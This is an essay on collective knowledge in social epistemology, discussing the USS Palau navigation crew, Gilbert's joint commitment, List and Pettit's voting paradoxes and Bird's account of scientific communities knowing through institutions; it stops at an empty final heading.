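# Collective knowledge that no individual member of a group possesses

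## What it means to say that a group knows something

Group knowledge is knowledge that people ascribe to a group itself, such as a crew, a jury, a company or a whole science. The main dispute about group knowledge in social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how people find out truths with the help of others, is whether a group can know something that none of its members knows. The stock example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who in the 1980s watched sailors navigate a US Navy ship near land without GPS. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins 1995) calls the ship the USS Palau and treats its navigation team as a single thinking system. One sailor took the bearing of a landmark from one side of the ship, a second did the same from the other side, a third read the depth of the water, and a fourth drew the bearings as lines on a chart to find where they crossed. Each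 had one reading or one step of the work, and philosophers who retell the case often say that the crew knew the ship's position.

### What knowledge usually requires

According to the traditional analysis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows a statement when it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified, meaning properly held and not a guess. Most philosophers now add that the belief must not be true by luck. The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave an early example of such luck, in which thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find water there under a rock. They had a reason to expect water and were right, but they did not know it was there. No complete analysis has won wide acceptance. Each requirement still has broad support, but each is awkward to apply to a group.

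Truth is the easiest requirement for knowledge to apply to a group, since a ship's position does not depend on who is looking for it. But people also use "knowledge" for whatever a community treats as settled. Some sociologists of science went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, David Bloor wanted to explain scientists' beliefs by social factors whether the beliefs were true or false. If knowledge requires truth, a community that agrees on something false does not know it, however firmly its members agree.

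Belief is harder to attribute to a group. A crew has no brain of its own, so anyone who says that it believes something must explain what that belief consists in. On Margaret Gilbert's influential account, the members jointly commit to act as a single believer would. Brad Wray objected that such a group only accepts a claim, which is less than believing it. Another response is to drop the requirement that knowledge involves belief, which some philosophers have wanted to do for individuals too. Colin Radford imagined a man, Albert, who thinks he is guessing when he gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died, but who gets that date and many others right because he once learned them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Critics answer that Albert either believes it tacitly or doesn't know it, so the example is weak support for the claim that groups can know without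 believing.

Justification is difficult to attribute to a group because philosophers distinguish having good reason to believe something from believing it for that reason, and a group can have the reason without the belief. When the sailors have called out their bearings but nobody has drawn the lines yet, the team has excellent reason to believe that the ship is at a certain point, but no one believes it. A group can also be required to ignore evidence its members have. Kallestrup's *Who Knows?* adapts a case from Frederick Schmitt in which every juror has heard from a reliable source that the defendant caused an accident. The judge tells the jurors to disregard hearsay, and the admissible evidence falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Each juror may well know who caused the accident, but the jury does not know, because it must work to the court's standards.

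When information passes between members of a group, the group can arrive at a true belief by luck. Suppose that the sailor who writes down the bearings mishears one by two degrees, and the sailor at the chart misdraws it by two degrees the other way. The errors cancel, so the position on the chart is right, and everyone on the bridge has reason to rely on it. Barba and Broncano (2021), in *Collective Epistemic Luck*, argue that such luck can keep a group's true belief from being knowledge, just as it does for a person. They also argue that the risk depends on how the group forms its belief, and is higher for groups that deliberate than for groups that vote anonymously.

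### Three things the sentence can mean

Someone who says "the crew knows the position" may have any of these in mind:

- the members' information would yield the position if they combined it;
- a procedure has produced a position in the crew's name, such as a mark on the chart;
- the crew itself is in a state of knowing, as a person can be.

Much of the disagreement about group knowledge comes from sliding between them.

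*Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know* (Koscholke, 2020) gives a clear example of information that a group's members have not yet combined. The founder of a lemonade company protects a secret recipe with a password that has as many characters as the company has employees. She tells employee 1 the first character. She tells employee 2 only that if the first character is such-and-such, then the second is such-and-such, and she gives each remaining employee a similar conditional about the next character. Only employee 1 knows any of the characters, but if the employees share what they were told, they can work through the conditionals from the first character to the last. Logicians use the term "distributed knowledge" for whatever follows from the members' combined information, even if the members never combine it.

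Koscholke argues that the employees, as a group, know the password in the ordinary sense. If they were in a sealed room and someone passed in a note asking for it, the right answer would come out, just as it would if the room held one person who knew it. An objector could cite an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. If a friend's letter confessing to a crime lies unopened on her desk, Lackey is in a position to know that the friend committed the crime, but she does not know it. Koscholke answers that people do know things they have never called to mind. For example, he says, anyone who knows that today is Thursday also knows that today is Thursday or the moon is made of cheese.

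That answer is too weak for the password case. A person can infer "Thursday or something else" from "Thursday" alone and at once, whereas working out the password takes nearly as many steps as there are employees, and every employee has to speak. The sealed room has a similar weakness, because the employees have already talked by the time the note comes out. A group that found out the password in the room would pass the test just as well as one that knew it all along. Koscholke does not regard the arguments as conclusive either.

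An answer given in the group's name is easier to recognise. According to Charles Bazerman's review of Hutchins's book in *Review Symposium* (1996), two sailors on the Palau sighted landmarks at an agreed moment and reported over the intercom, a recorder logged the bearings and read them aloud, and a plotter marked them on the chart. The team, of up to ten people, usually completed this cycle every three minutes. The result belongs to the team in a plain sense, since the team's procedure produces it and the ship steers by it. But Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, doubts that this is enough to make the team a thinker. It may be useful to describe the sailors and their instruments as carrying out a computation, but a lot of computation happens that nobody calls thought. A group's official answer can also be false, as when a jury convicts an innocent defendant.

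Saying that the group itself knows something is a stronger claim, and it requires a group that is capable of knowing. Kallestrup reserves group knowledge for collections of people who have assigned roles, common aims and joint intentions, such as a university committee but not the inhabitants of Edinburgh. People praise and blame organisations for what they knew, whereas they do not hold flowers responsible, even though they say that flowers know when to blossom. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* gives the example of the Bush administration. If the administration bears responsibility for wrongly invading Iraq, it matters a great deal whether it knew, or should have known, that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. This is a good reason to take talk of group knowledge seriously, but it does not settle whether the knowledge is anything beyond what certain officials knew.

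### Members' knowledge and members' minds

A summative account holds that a group knows something only because some, most or all of its members know it. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup, 2022) quotes Anthony Quinton, who held that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is just to say that all or most industrial workers are. Counting members works badly for organisations. A government, for example, may know something because a few ministers know it, even if its civil servants do not. Kallestrup therefore considers a version that counts only operative members, meaning those with the authority to decide for the group.

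On a non-summative account, a group can know something that no member knows. In the jury example, the members know something that the group does not. This counts against the simple view that a group knows whatever all its members know, but a defender of non-summative accounts still needs an example in which the group knows something that no member does.

Philosophers also ask whether group knowledge supervenes on the members' minds, meaning that what a group knows cannot differ unless something in those minds differs. Two crews might have members with exactly the same thoughts, memories and habits, while one crew's logbook contains the correct bearings and seawater has ruined that page in the other's. If supervenience holds, the two crews know the same things. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, reject supervenience because they think a group's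 knowledge can depend on a notebook or a computer as well as on people.

Kallestrup takes a position in between, holding that some group knowledge does not reduce to any member's knowing the same thing, but that features of individuals determine all of it. These features include what people do and how they are related to one another, as well as what is in their heads. The password case fits this view well. If the employees know the password together, they do so entirely through what the founder told each of them, and nobody needs to consult a written record.

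### Carter's moderate and radical claims

Non-summative accounts differ in how little they require of a group's members. In *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat*, Carter distinguishes the moderate claim that a group can know something no member knows from the radical claim that a group can know something no member is even aware of. By "not aware" Carter means completely oblivious.

Carter illustrates the moderate claim with a committee of three experts who have to date a pot. They use a standard laboratory method, pool their evidence and agree on a date of about 14,000 BC. All three are also young-earth creationists, and each privately believes that the earth and everything on it, including the pot, is less than 6,000 years old. None of them believes the committee's finding, so none of them knows it. If group belief is a matter of joint commitment, the committee still knows it. A reader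 who thinks that only individuals can have beliefs will say that the committee has issued a well-supported answer in its own name, but that nobody knows how old the pot is.

The experts are at least aware of the finding they do not believe. Carter attributes to Alexander Bird the radical claim that a group can know something none of its members is aware of. For Bird, a scientific community can know a published result that every living scientist has forgotten. The line between the two claims is not always sharp. The lemonade company's last employee does not know the last character but is not completely unaware of it, having heard it mentioned in an "if" clause.

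Hiller and Randall accept the radical claim and deny supervenience, but Carter points out that the radical claim does not by itself rule out supervenience. A group's relation to a fact can depend on what is in its members' heads even if none of them is aware of that fact.

### Knowing a conclusion and holding its grounds

Hiller and Randall tell the Palau story as one in which no crew member knows where the ship is. Faulkner (2022) disagrees in *Collective and extended knowledge*. In Faulkner's account, the plotter fixes the position from the bearings and checks it by comparing the depth on the chart with the measured depth. At the end of this cycle, the head of navigation knows the position and tells the captain, who then knows it too. Faulkner's version is more believable, since the point of plotting a position is that someone on the bridge can read it off the chart. It also fits Bazerman's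 description, in which no one person is aware, at any moment, of everything going on in the process.

The crew, then, mainly divides up the grounds for its conclusion. The conclusion is that the ship is at a certain place, and the grounds are the sightings, the depth reading and the calculations that support it. *Learning to navigate* (Hutchins, 1993) reports that in open water one person usually does the navigation alone, and that person can have both the conclusion and its grounds. Near port, the measurements have to be taken at almost the same moment, which takes a team. Several people may then have the conclusion although nobody has made all the observations behind it.

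The captain has testimonial knowledge, which is knowledge gained by being told. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that the captain needs independent reasons to think the head of navigation is trustworthy, while those in the tradition of Thomas Reid hold that it is enough to have no reason for doubt. Faulkner's point holds on either view, because a reason to trust the speaker is not a measurement of the ship's position, and without the measurements the captain would have nothing to learn. The captain's knowledge rests on grounds that other people produced and that the logbook preserves. In the same way, a scientist can learn a result from an article outside her field without being able to follow the argument for it.

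Faulkner also concludes that collective knowledge can exist without a collective that does the knowing, which bears on the debate about group minds. On this account, adequate grounds must exist, and some person or group must be able to find them and recognise that they are adequate.

The distinction between conclusion and grounds makes convincing examples of the moderate claim harder to find. Kallestrup imagines a physicist who confirms an interpretation of string theory and a mathematician who proves that parallel universes exist if that interpretation is correct. Without discussing their results with each other, they send them to an assistant, who completes a draft written in advance and publishes the paper. Kallestrup says that the team now knows that parallel universes exist but that no one in it does, including the assistant, because the assistant cannot grasp the physics or the mathematics.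 But an assistant who understands the sentence "parallel universes exist", and who has it on the authority of two experts that the premises are true, seems able to know the conclusion by testimony, just as the captain can know the ship's position without having taken the bearings. The example works only if the assistant cannot understand even that sentence or is replaced by a machine. Even then, it stops working when the physicist reads the paper, because a member of the team then knows the conclusion.

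## Gilbert's account and voting rules: group views that no member holds

The committee of three creationists dated a pot to 14,000 BC, though each member privately rejected that date. Margaret Gilbert explains how a group can come to hold such a view by a commitment that the members make together, while Christian List and Philip Pettit explain it by the rule that turns members' votes into a verdict.

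### How a joint commitment works

In *Modelling collective belief*, Gilbert (1987) argued that summative accounts are wrong about what people ordinarily mean when they say that a group believes something. On her account, a group believes a statement p if and only if its members are jointly committed to believe p as a body.

A personal decision is the simplest kind of commitment. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, imagines Sophia, who decides to have lunch at one café and absent-mindedly walks the other way. Sophia has made a mistake by her own standard, even if she chose the café on a whim, but she can end the commitment by changing her mind. Making a joint commitment takes more than one person. Each must openly express readiness to be committed together with the others, and it must be common knowledge among them that everyone has done so. Bob and Lily make a joint commitment when he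 says "Shall we dance?" and she says "Yes! Let's". Neither can then cancel it alone, unless they have some special understanding that allows it.

To believe something "as a body" is to speak and act together as one believer would. Gilbert does not suppose that this creates a new centre of consciousness. The members owe it to one another not to contradict the group's view when they speak as members. How much else they owe depends on the view. People who jointly believe that smoking is bad have a reason not to smoke, while people who jointly believe in the big bang can mostly carry on as before.

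Gilbert and Pilchman give an example in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Joe meets Karen and says "Lovely day!" because he wants to say something pleasant, and Karen agrees because she wants to be agreeable. When they run into Fred, who grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Gilbert and Pilchman hold that Karen's statement is correct whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather. Joe could still say that he personally has doubts, but if he flatly called the day miserable, Karen would be entitled to object.

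The example shows why a group can believe something that none of its members believes. Joe and Karen only had to express their readiness to let the view stand as the group's view, and people do that for many reasons, such as to end a discussion or to please someone powerful. They may later come to believe it themselves, but Gilbert's account doesn't require them to.

A defender of summative accounts can reply that Karen, too, was just being polite to Fred. Gilbert's better evidence is the right to object. If two people merely happen to share an opinion, neither wrongs the other by dropping it, so the right must come from something besides the shared opinion. But Karen might object only because Joe's earlier remark had misled her about what he thought, which would explain her objection without a group belief.

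Gilbert also allows members to commit themselves in advance to whatever view their leader declares, so they may not know what they are committed to believing. This brings her account closer to Carter's radical claim, although the leader at least knows the view.

### What would make the view knowledge

Joe and Karen's view of the weather would not be knowledge even if the day was lovely, because they adopted it out of politeness and not for good reasons.

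Raimo Tuomela's idea of operative members helps identify whose reasons count. If a company's directors settle what the company believes about a product's safety, the test results the directors relied on matter more than what the receptionist has heard. According to Kallestrup, Raul Hakli, Brad Wray and Kay Mathiesen all propose that a group's knowledge is justified true acceptance rather than justified true belief, so a group can know something without strictly believing it.

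Kristina Rolin is more concerned with how members can rely on claims they could not defend themselves. According to Andersen's *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change* (2017), Rolin proposes that scientists jointly commit to certain background assumptions, and that this commitment obliges the relevant experts to defend an assumption when someone properly challenges it. A biologist can then responsibly use a statistical method without being able to justify it, because a statistician is obliged to defend it. Andersen doubts that a whole community would take on such obligations for a mere assumption, and asks how its members would decide which assumptions to include. Rolin's proposal also works only if the experts have good answers, since a duty to defend a claim is not evidence for it.

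Kallestrup also reverses the earlier jury case, so that the group seems to have justification that its members lack. The police report, camera footage and eyewitnesses establish beyond reasonable doubt that a driver is guilty of careless driving. Every juror has also heard, from a source that is usually reliable but wrong this time, that the driver was at home. The judge again excludes the hearsay, and the jury convicts. Kallestrup says that the jury knows the driver is guilty but that no juror does, because each juror's belief in the alibi is a defeater, meaning that it removes the juror's justification for believing the driver is guilty.

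Jennifer Lackey objects that the rule against hearsay is a legal one. It protects a party's right to cross-examine, and hearsay can still be good evidence of what happened. Kallestrup replies that a criminal court cannot form beliefs outside its legal role, so the rules of that role determine what counts as evidence for it. This reply gives a group's rules too much power. By the same reasoning, a company could protect its claim to know that a product is safe by adopting a rule against reading complaints. The jury was also partly lucky to be right. The hearsay came from a usually reliable source, and a person who ignored such a source and turned out to be right would have a doubtful claim to know. Carter argues more generally that joint-commitment accounts have trouble explaining how defeaters take away a group's knowledge.

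### Belief or acceptance

Many critics agree that groups form joint commitments but deny that the result is belief. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise, whatever one feels. A lawyer who thinks a client is guilty may still accept the client's innocence for a closing speech. Organisations have no feelings, so Cohen concluded that they can accept things but not believe them.

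Later critics, whom Gilbert calls rejectionists, mostly don't appeal to feelings. They argue that belief is involuntary, depends on evidence and aims at truth, whereas acceptance is voluntary and serves practical ends. By these criteria, Joe and Karen's agreement about the weather looks much more like acceptance than belief.

Gilbert's reply, as Gilbert and Pilchman set it out, starts from the premise that an agent can accept something only by its own will. Suppose that six strangers are in a train compartment and have not even looked at one another. If one says that it is too stuffy and the rest murmur agreement, then on Gilbert's account they jointly believe that the compartment is stuffy, and their commitment to that belief makes them a group for the first time. Since the group did not exist beforehand, it could not have formed the belief by its own will, so the belief is not acceptance.

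The rejectionists also have to address the case of an existing group that decides what to believe. Gilbert imagines a couple, Fran and Trudy, who agree that they need to believe their future is bright. She points out that this decision does not give them the belief, because one of them still has to say "Our future is indeed bright!" and the other has to agree. Hakli answers that nothing special prevents them from taking that further step, so they can form the belief at will. Gilbert and Pilchman note that the couple might get interrupted or lose interest first, but any act of will can fail, so this does not refute Hakli's point.

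Gilbert and Pilchman think the whole dispute has the wrong starting point, because philosophers worked out both definitions by thinking about individuals, and a group's state may fit neither. They suggest studying group belief on its own terms first, then asking what it has in common with a person's. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* proposes a smaller change, replacing the commitment to "believe as a body" with a joint commitment to p as true.

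For knowledge, what a group's view is called matters less than whether the group would give it up if the evidence turned against it. Wray (2024) argues that the weight of the evidence, not the members' commitments to one another, is the main constraint on how a scientific group revises its beliefs. If Wray is right, some group views change with the evidence, as knowledge should, but not because of the joint commitment. A joint commitment can survive contrary evidence, as Joe and Karen's agreement could survive a thunderstorm.

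### Views produced by voting

A vote can produce a conclusion that no member holds, even when every member is sincere and consistent. Suppose three inspectors must decide whether a bridge is safe. They agree that it is safe if and only if its foundations are sound (P), its cables are sound (Q) and its deck is sound (R).

| | P | Q | R | P and Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | no | no |
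| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carol | no | yes | yes | no |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If the inspectors vote on each part and draw the conclusion from the results, they must declare the bridge safe, even though each of them thinks it is unsafe.

This requires at least three premises. Any two majorities in the same group share at least one member, so with only two premises, someone must accept both and, if consistent, the conclusion as well. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* gives a two-premise example. A panel of three experts votes on whether a city's air pollution exceeds a certain level, whether pollution above that level would raise residents' risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents do face a raised risk. The panel accepts each premise by two votes to one but rejects the conclusion by the same margin, so its majority judgements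 are inconsistent, although one expert accepts all three statements.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty altogether. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that it is general. In List's later statement of the theorem, a group judging statements that are linked in this way cannot have a rule that always delivers complete and consistent judgements and also meets three conditions:

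- it works for every possible combination of consistent individual judgements;
- it gives every member's judgements equal weight;
- it settles each statement by the members' judgements on that statement alone, and in the same way for every statement.

Groups therefore have to give up at least one of the conditions. The inspectors could vote only on whether the bridge is safe, and they would say no without taking a position on the parts. They could let one person decide. Or they could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, which breaks the last condition because it treats the premises differently from the conclusion. List calls this the premise-based procedure, and a group that follows it looks most like an agent with reasons for what it concludes. But the outcome depends on which propositions the group uses as premises. If the chair asked for votes on the foundations, the cables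 and the safety of the whole bridge, the inspectors would vote that the foundations and cables were sound and the bridge was unsafe. They would then have to conclude that the deck was unsound, which only Ann believes.

For List and Pettit, a group agent is a group whose behaviour reliably meets certain standards of rationality, including consistency. On this view, there is nothing mysterious about the inspectors' conclusion, because their views on the three parts and the rule they follow determine it, regardless of what they think about the bridge as a whole.

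### When the conclusion could count as knowledge

A committee's judgments can be consistent but false, as when it declares an unsafe bridge safe. List therefore adds a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which an agent knows a true statement if the agent believes it, would believe it if it were true, and would not believe it if it were false. List measures the last two conditions by how likely the group is to accept a statement when the statement is true, and how likely the group is not to accept it when it is false.

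Suppose that each inspector is right about each part 90 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority of the three is then right about each part 97 percent of the time. The majority is right about all three parts 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for an inspector working alone.

The particular votes in the table are much weaker evidence. When a part passes by two votes to one, the vote against cancels one of the votes in favour, leaving no more evidence than a single inspector's opinion. If each part had a 50 percent chance of being sound before the inspection, it now has a 90 percent chance, and the whole bridge has a 73 percent chance of being safe. That is too low to say that the committee knows the bridge is safe, even if it is.

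The inspectors should also revise their own views once they see the count. Before the vote, Ann thinks the bridge has only about an 8 percent chance of being safe, because she is fairly sure the deck is unsound. If she trusts Ben and Carol as much as herself, she should reach the committee's 73 percent after seeing their votes. The gap between the group's view and its members' views lasts only if the members ignore one another's votes or have reason to trust themselves more than the others.

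A larger group that divides the work makes a stronger case. Each member judges only one premise, in what List calls the distributed premise-based procedure. Suppose 51 inspectors form three teams of 17, one for each part of the bridge, and each inspector is right 80 percent of the time. If all three parts are sound, the teams' majority votes will all be correct about 99 percent of the time, and the teams will very rarely pass a bridge with a faulty part. Until someone combines the three results, no inspector has good grounds to think the whole bridge is safe. Smaller teams lose some of the benefit of numbers, but modest expertise makes up for it. List calculates that with 51 people and three premises, specialists need to be right only about 67 percent of the time to do better than non-specialists who are right 60 percent of the time.

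These figures depend on assumptions that real committees often break. If the inspectors all copied one confident colleague, their 17 votes would be little more reliable than one. Voting on the parts can also leave out good evidence. If Ann, Ben and Carol had each watched the bridge sway dangerously, they would have reason to think it unsafe beyond their opinions of its parts, but the rule would not count what they saw. In cases like these, the declaration that the bridge is safe is only an output of the rule, and if true, it is true by luck.

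The members must also be connected to the rule. A journalist could poll Ann, Ben and Carol separately and work out that "the inspectors" consider the bridge safe. Kallestrup says an observer constructs such totals for a descriptive purpose, and a total that plays no part in what the inspectors do probably isn't their knowledge. On Gilbert's account, the inspectors are connected to the rule if they agree beforehand to stand by whatever the premise votes imply. They are then jointly committed to the conclusion even though none of them believes it.

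### Groups of strangers

Gilbert's account does not require members to have met. Weatherall and Gilbert (2015), in *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, apply it to string theorists, a scattered group of physicists working on one fundamental theory. They argue that joint commitment explains features of the community that the physicist Lee Smolin had described, and that it can make it harder for new ideas to get a fair hearing. Andersen explains such resistance more simply. Scientists will be slow to abandon a view that is widely believed and that much other work relies on, whether or not they are jointly committed to it.

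Andersen thinks whole communities rarely form joint commitments. The best candidate is a 1994 consensus conference on treating ulcers, held by the US National Institutes of Health, where a panel of 14 experts heard 22 speakers, took comments from the floor and issued a statement. Andersen finds it plausible that the wider research community tacitly let the statement stand as its own view. But Andersen says a joint commitment exists only if members are aware of it, so a researcher who had never heard of the conference could not have agreed to the statement by keeping quiet. Wray argues that research teams, whose members depend on one another's work, can have beliefs of their own, but that scientific communities, held together mainly by similar ways of thinking, cannot.

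People who do not know of one another cannot make a basic joint commitment, because they have no common knowledge of who has agreed. Suppose an organiser hires the 51 bridge inspectors separately and tells none of them about the others. Each inspector may have a joint commitment with the organiser, but these 51 pairs do not form a group of 51 inspectors. The inspectors also cannot authorise the organiser to speak for them all, because doing so would itself require a joint commitment among them.

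The voting procedure works just as well if the inspectors are strangers who send in their answers by post. It may work better, since people who never talk cannot copy one another. List requires an institution that lets the group declare a view as its own, which a crowd in London's Leicester Square lacks. The hired inspectors are a borderline case. The organiser has a procedure for reaching verdicts, but the inspectors have no shared aim and do not know that there is a "we" that could hold the verdict. Kallestrup denies that the British electorate is a group for similar reasons, although its members vote under common rules.

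It is also possible that some individual would know a verdict reached in this way. Like the captain of the Palau, an organiser who adds up the votes can know the conclusion without having gathered the grounds for it.

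## Bird's account: a community knows through its institutions

Alexander Bird argues that institutions such as journals and peer review do for a scientific community what a person's knowledge does for that person. He calls this kind of knowledge "social knowing" and developed the account in *Social Knowing* (2010), a 2014 chapter and the book *Knowing Science* (2022). On his account, a community can know a result even if no living scientist believes it or has ever heard of it. This would explain how the world's semiconductor physicists could know something together, though most of them have never met. Gilbert's joint commitments and List and Pettit's voting rules don't explain it, because the physicists don't vote on results and nobody has asked them to stand by one another's views.

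### What makes scientists one knower

In his 2014 chapter *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird asks when a collection of people is more than the sum of its members, drawing on the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Durkheim thought that some societies hold together because their members are alike, and others because their members do different work and need one another, as the organs of a body do. Bird thinks this division of labour binds scientists into a single subject that can know things. A physicist testing a new material, for example, may depend on one colleague's theory, another's instrument and a third's statistical method.

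Wray, by contrast, thinks such dependence binds research teams but not whole scientific communities. Pharr (2025), in *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?*, points out that most articles in the leading semiconductor journals have between two and twenty authors and also draw on other scholars' work. Co-authorship shows dependence only within teams, which Wray accepts, so Bird's account needs the support of teams' use of one another's work.

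Bird next draws an analogy between a person and a society. A person's senses, memory and reasoning supply mostly true information, which the person uses to act and to draw further conclusions. Bird looks for parts of a society that do the same jobs. He uses this analogy instead of applying an analysis of individual knowledge to groups, because he suspects that no true analysis exists. He therefore avoids the debate over whether a group's view is belief or mere acceptance. But without an analysis, it is harder to say how closely a community must resemble a person to count as knowing.

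### Three conditions

Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, quotes the three conditions that Bird sets for a group that can know:

- it has characteristic outputs that are propositional, meaning statements that can be true or false;
- it has characteristic mechanisms whose function is to make those outputs more likely to be true;
- its outputs feed into social action or into further inquiry.

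Semiconductor physicists typically produce articles in journals such as *Physical Review B*, though they also produce talks, posters and textbooks. They also pass on techniques, equipment and skills, which are not statements. Bird answers that people usually have to describe a technique to share it with a whole field. Ross, in a 2023 review of *Knowing Science*, is less sure that statements and skills can be separated so neatly. He is an experimental economist, and much of what his laboratory knows is how to take measurements and make estimates. This limits Bird's account more than it refutes it, since Bird claims only that science has structures that typically produce statements. But it matters for old results, because an article may be useless once nobody has the skill to apply it.

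Peer review is the most familiar mechanism for promoting truth. Referees ask whether the methods were appropriate and whether the result fits earlier experiments. Practical use is another check, since a chip designed on a false theory will probably not work. However, Bird's wording is weak, because a mechanism can have the function of promoting truth and be bad at it, just as a faulty smoke alarm still has the function of detecting smoke. Pharr's version of the account requires the mechanisms to be reliable enough for the group to know.

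The physicists' results meet the last condition when engineers use them to design computer chips or the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and when other physicists base new experiments on them. A research institute that locked away every report as soon as it was finished would not meet the condition, however good the reports were.

In 2010 Bird also wrote that a fact known to some or many individuals becomes socially known when it is accessible. Jennifer Lackey combined this with Bird's three conditions into a definition, on which a social structure knows that p if and only if p is true, the structure meets the three conditions, and the members who need the information that p can access it. Povich accepts this definition but points out that Bird never gave necessary and sufficient conditions. Pharr instead lists jointly sufficient conditions, adding divided labour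 and leaving out access.

The choice of version affects which objections count against Bird. Suppose two errors in a journal article cancel, as the two sailors' errors did on the chart, so that its conclusion is true by luck. Under Lackey's definition, the community still knows the conclusion. This is a good objection to the definition, but Bird can avoid it by saying that his conditions describe the kind of group that can know things, without specifying everything such a group knows.

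### Dr Q. and Dr N.

Bird supports his view with two imagined scientists. Dr Q. is a recluse who makes a discovery, tells nobody and dies with her results hidden. She knew the result, but the scientific community did not, because she never published it. Dr N. publishes a result in a reputable journal and then dies, and everyone else who knew of it forgets it. Someone later finds the article. Bird holds that the community knew Dr N.'s result throughout, even when no living person did, and that it would have known it even if nobody had ever found the article, so long as somebody could have.

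The two cases show that one scientist's knowing something is neither enough for social knowing nor required for it. This does not yet show that social knowing fails to supervene on members' minds. The bridge inspectors' verdict also differed from what each of them thought, yet their opinions and their rule settled it completely. Bird needs to compare the cases directly:

1. Suppose that nobody now alive has heard of a certain true result.
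2. In one possible history, the result is in Dr Q.'s private notes. In another, it is in Dr N.'s article, in a journal that scientists can search.
3. The scientists now alive have the same beliefs, memories and habits in both histories.
4. The community knows the result in Dr N.'s history but not in Dr Q.'s.
5. So what a community knows can differ without any difference in its members' minds.

One gap is that the two histories differ in what people used to think. Referees and readers once had Dr N.'s result in mind, while only Dr Q. ever had hers in mind. A critic could therefore say that a community's knowledge depends on its members' past and present minds. To deal with this, we can change the example so that Dr N. publishes in both histories and everyone forgets, but in one of them a fire destroys every copy of the article before anyone notices. The members' minds then have the same past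 and present in both histories.

The fire is also a problem for Kallestrup, who calls Bird's view "strong inflationist" and traces all group knowledge to features of individuals. Dr N.'s publishing is such a feature, but a fire nobody has noticed is not obviously one.

The argument then depends on step 4, which Lackey rejects because she thinks the community is in a position to know Dr N.'s result but doesn't know it. The later rediscovery of the article gives Bird some support, since the person who finds it doesn't have to make the discovery again. But people can also look up a telephone number they didn't know without having to discover it, so this doesn't show that the community already knew the result.

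Ordinary speech partly supports Bird's account. In *Being known*, Pruss (2025), who does not discuss Bird, imagines a mathematics paper that calls the necessary and sufficient conditions for something "known" and cites an article from 1967. The conditions are so long that no reader of the article remembers them all. The sentence still seems true, although nobody knows the conditions. Pruss guesses that more than half of the mathematics articles from fifty years ago contain a result like this. In another of his cases, which resembles Dr Q.'s, Alice knows that she is dying of thirst on a desert island, but it would be odd to say that "it is known". These examples show that "known" can mean something other than "known by someone", but they do not show that the knower is a community.

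According to Jhun's (2025) review, *Knowing Science* also uses the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which everyone knows that the emperor is naked but there is no social knowledge of it. On Bird's conditions, this is because nobody has said that he is naked, so the fact cannot affect what the court does, and the procession goes on. Gilbert once suggested that a defender of summative accounts could reply that a group knows something only if its members also know that the others know it. This reply accounts for the emperor case but doesn't help with Dr N., where no member knows the result.

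Faria (2025) defends Bird on different grounds, citing the division of labour in research teams, where no member fully understands the others' tasks. But the crew of the Palau also divided their work, and the captain still knew where the ship was because the crew reported it. Dr N.'s case is stronger evidence for Bird because nobody knows even the conclusion.

### How easy access must be

Pruss suggests, very roughly, that something "is known" when somebody has known it and it is accessible to anyone with the appropriate skill and time. He admits that "appropriate" is hard to define. The definition has to count searching an index as access but exclude breaking into Dr Q.'s house, even though someone with some scientific training could find her notes that way in an afternoon.

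Pruss also cares about access because he thinks human knowledge gains most when a result becomes available to people who can use it. Suppose a scientist makes a discovery, 20 experts learn of it at a conference, another 100 people read the article, and a million people watch a video about it. If the discovery's value were the sum of its value to each person who knows it, and each person added one unit, almost all of the value would come from the video. Pruss thinks this is wrong and that the big gain comes at the discovery or the conference. His argument helps explain why scientists publish work that few people will read, but a critic can accept that having a result on record is valuable without calling the record knowledge.

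A forgotten library book is a harder case than Dr N.'s article, because it may be difficult to find or may never have passed any check. Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, think a group can know stored information that is hard to reach. If a computer failure cuts a group off from its archives, they think the group still knows what is in them, even if the repair takes a lot of work. Hiller and Randall put more weight on whether the group has a practice of consulting its archives. Scientists expect to find old work through indexes. In their view, a similar group that could read the same articles, but had no regular practice of looking for them, would not know what was in them.

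By this test, a community knows what is in a sound book if its specialists would find the book through their usual searches, even if nobody has borrowed it for decades. It is less clear whether the community knows what is in a book that a librarian has catalogued under the wrong title. The book is intact, like the archive behind the broken network, but the usual search will miss it. Perhaps the difference is that people will notice and repair the broken network, whereas no one may ever notice the wrong title. Bird's account needs some distinction of this kind, and any way of drawing it will be somewhat arbitrary.

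Hiller and Randall are stricter about conclusions that a group has not yet drawn. They imagine mathematicians who will need three years to prove a theorem. In the first week the group is already able to prove it eventually, but doesn't yet know the theorem.

Dr Q. and Dr N. also differ in more than access. Suppose Dr Q. had left her notes to a public library, which catalogued them correctly. Any scientist could then find them, but no referee would have checked them. Bird's condition about truth gives a reason to say that the community still does not know the result. The original contrast between the two scientists therefore doesn't prove that access explains why the community knows one result and not the other.

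### Dropping the access condition

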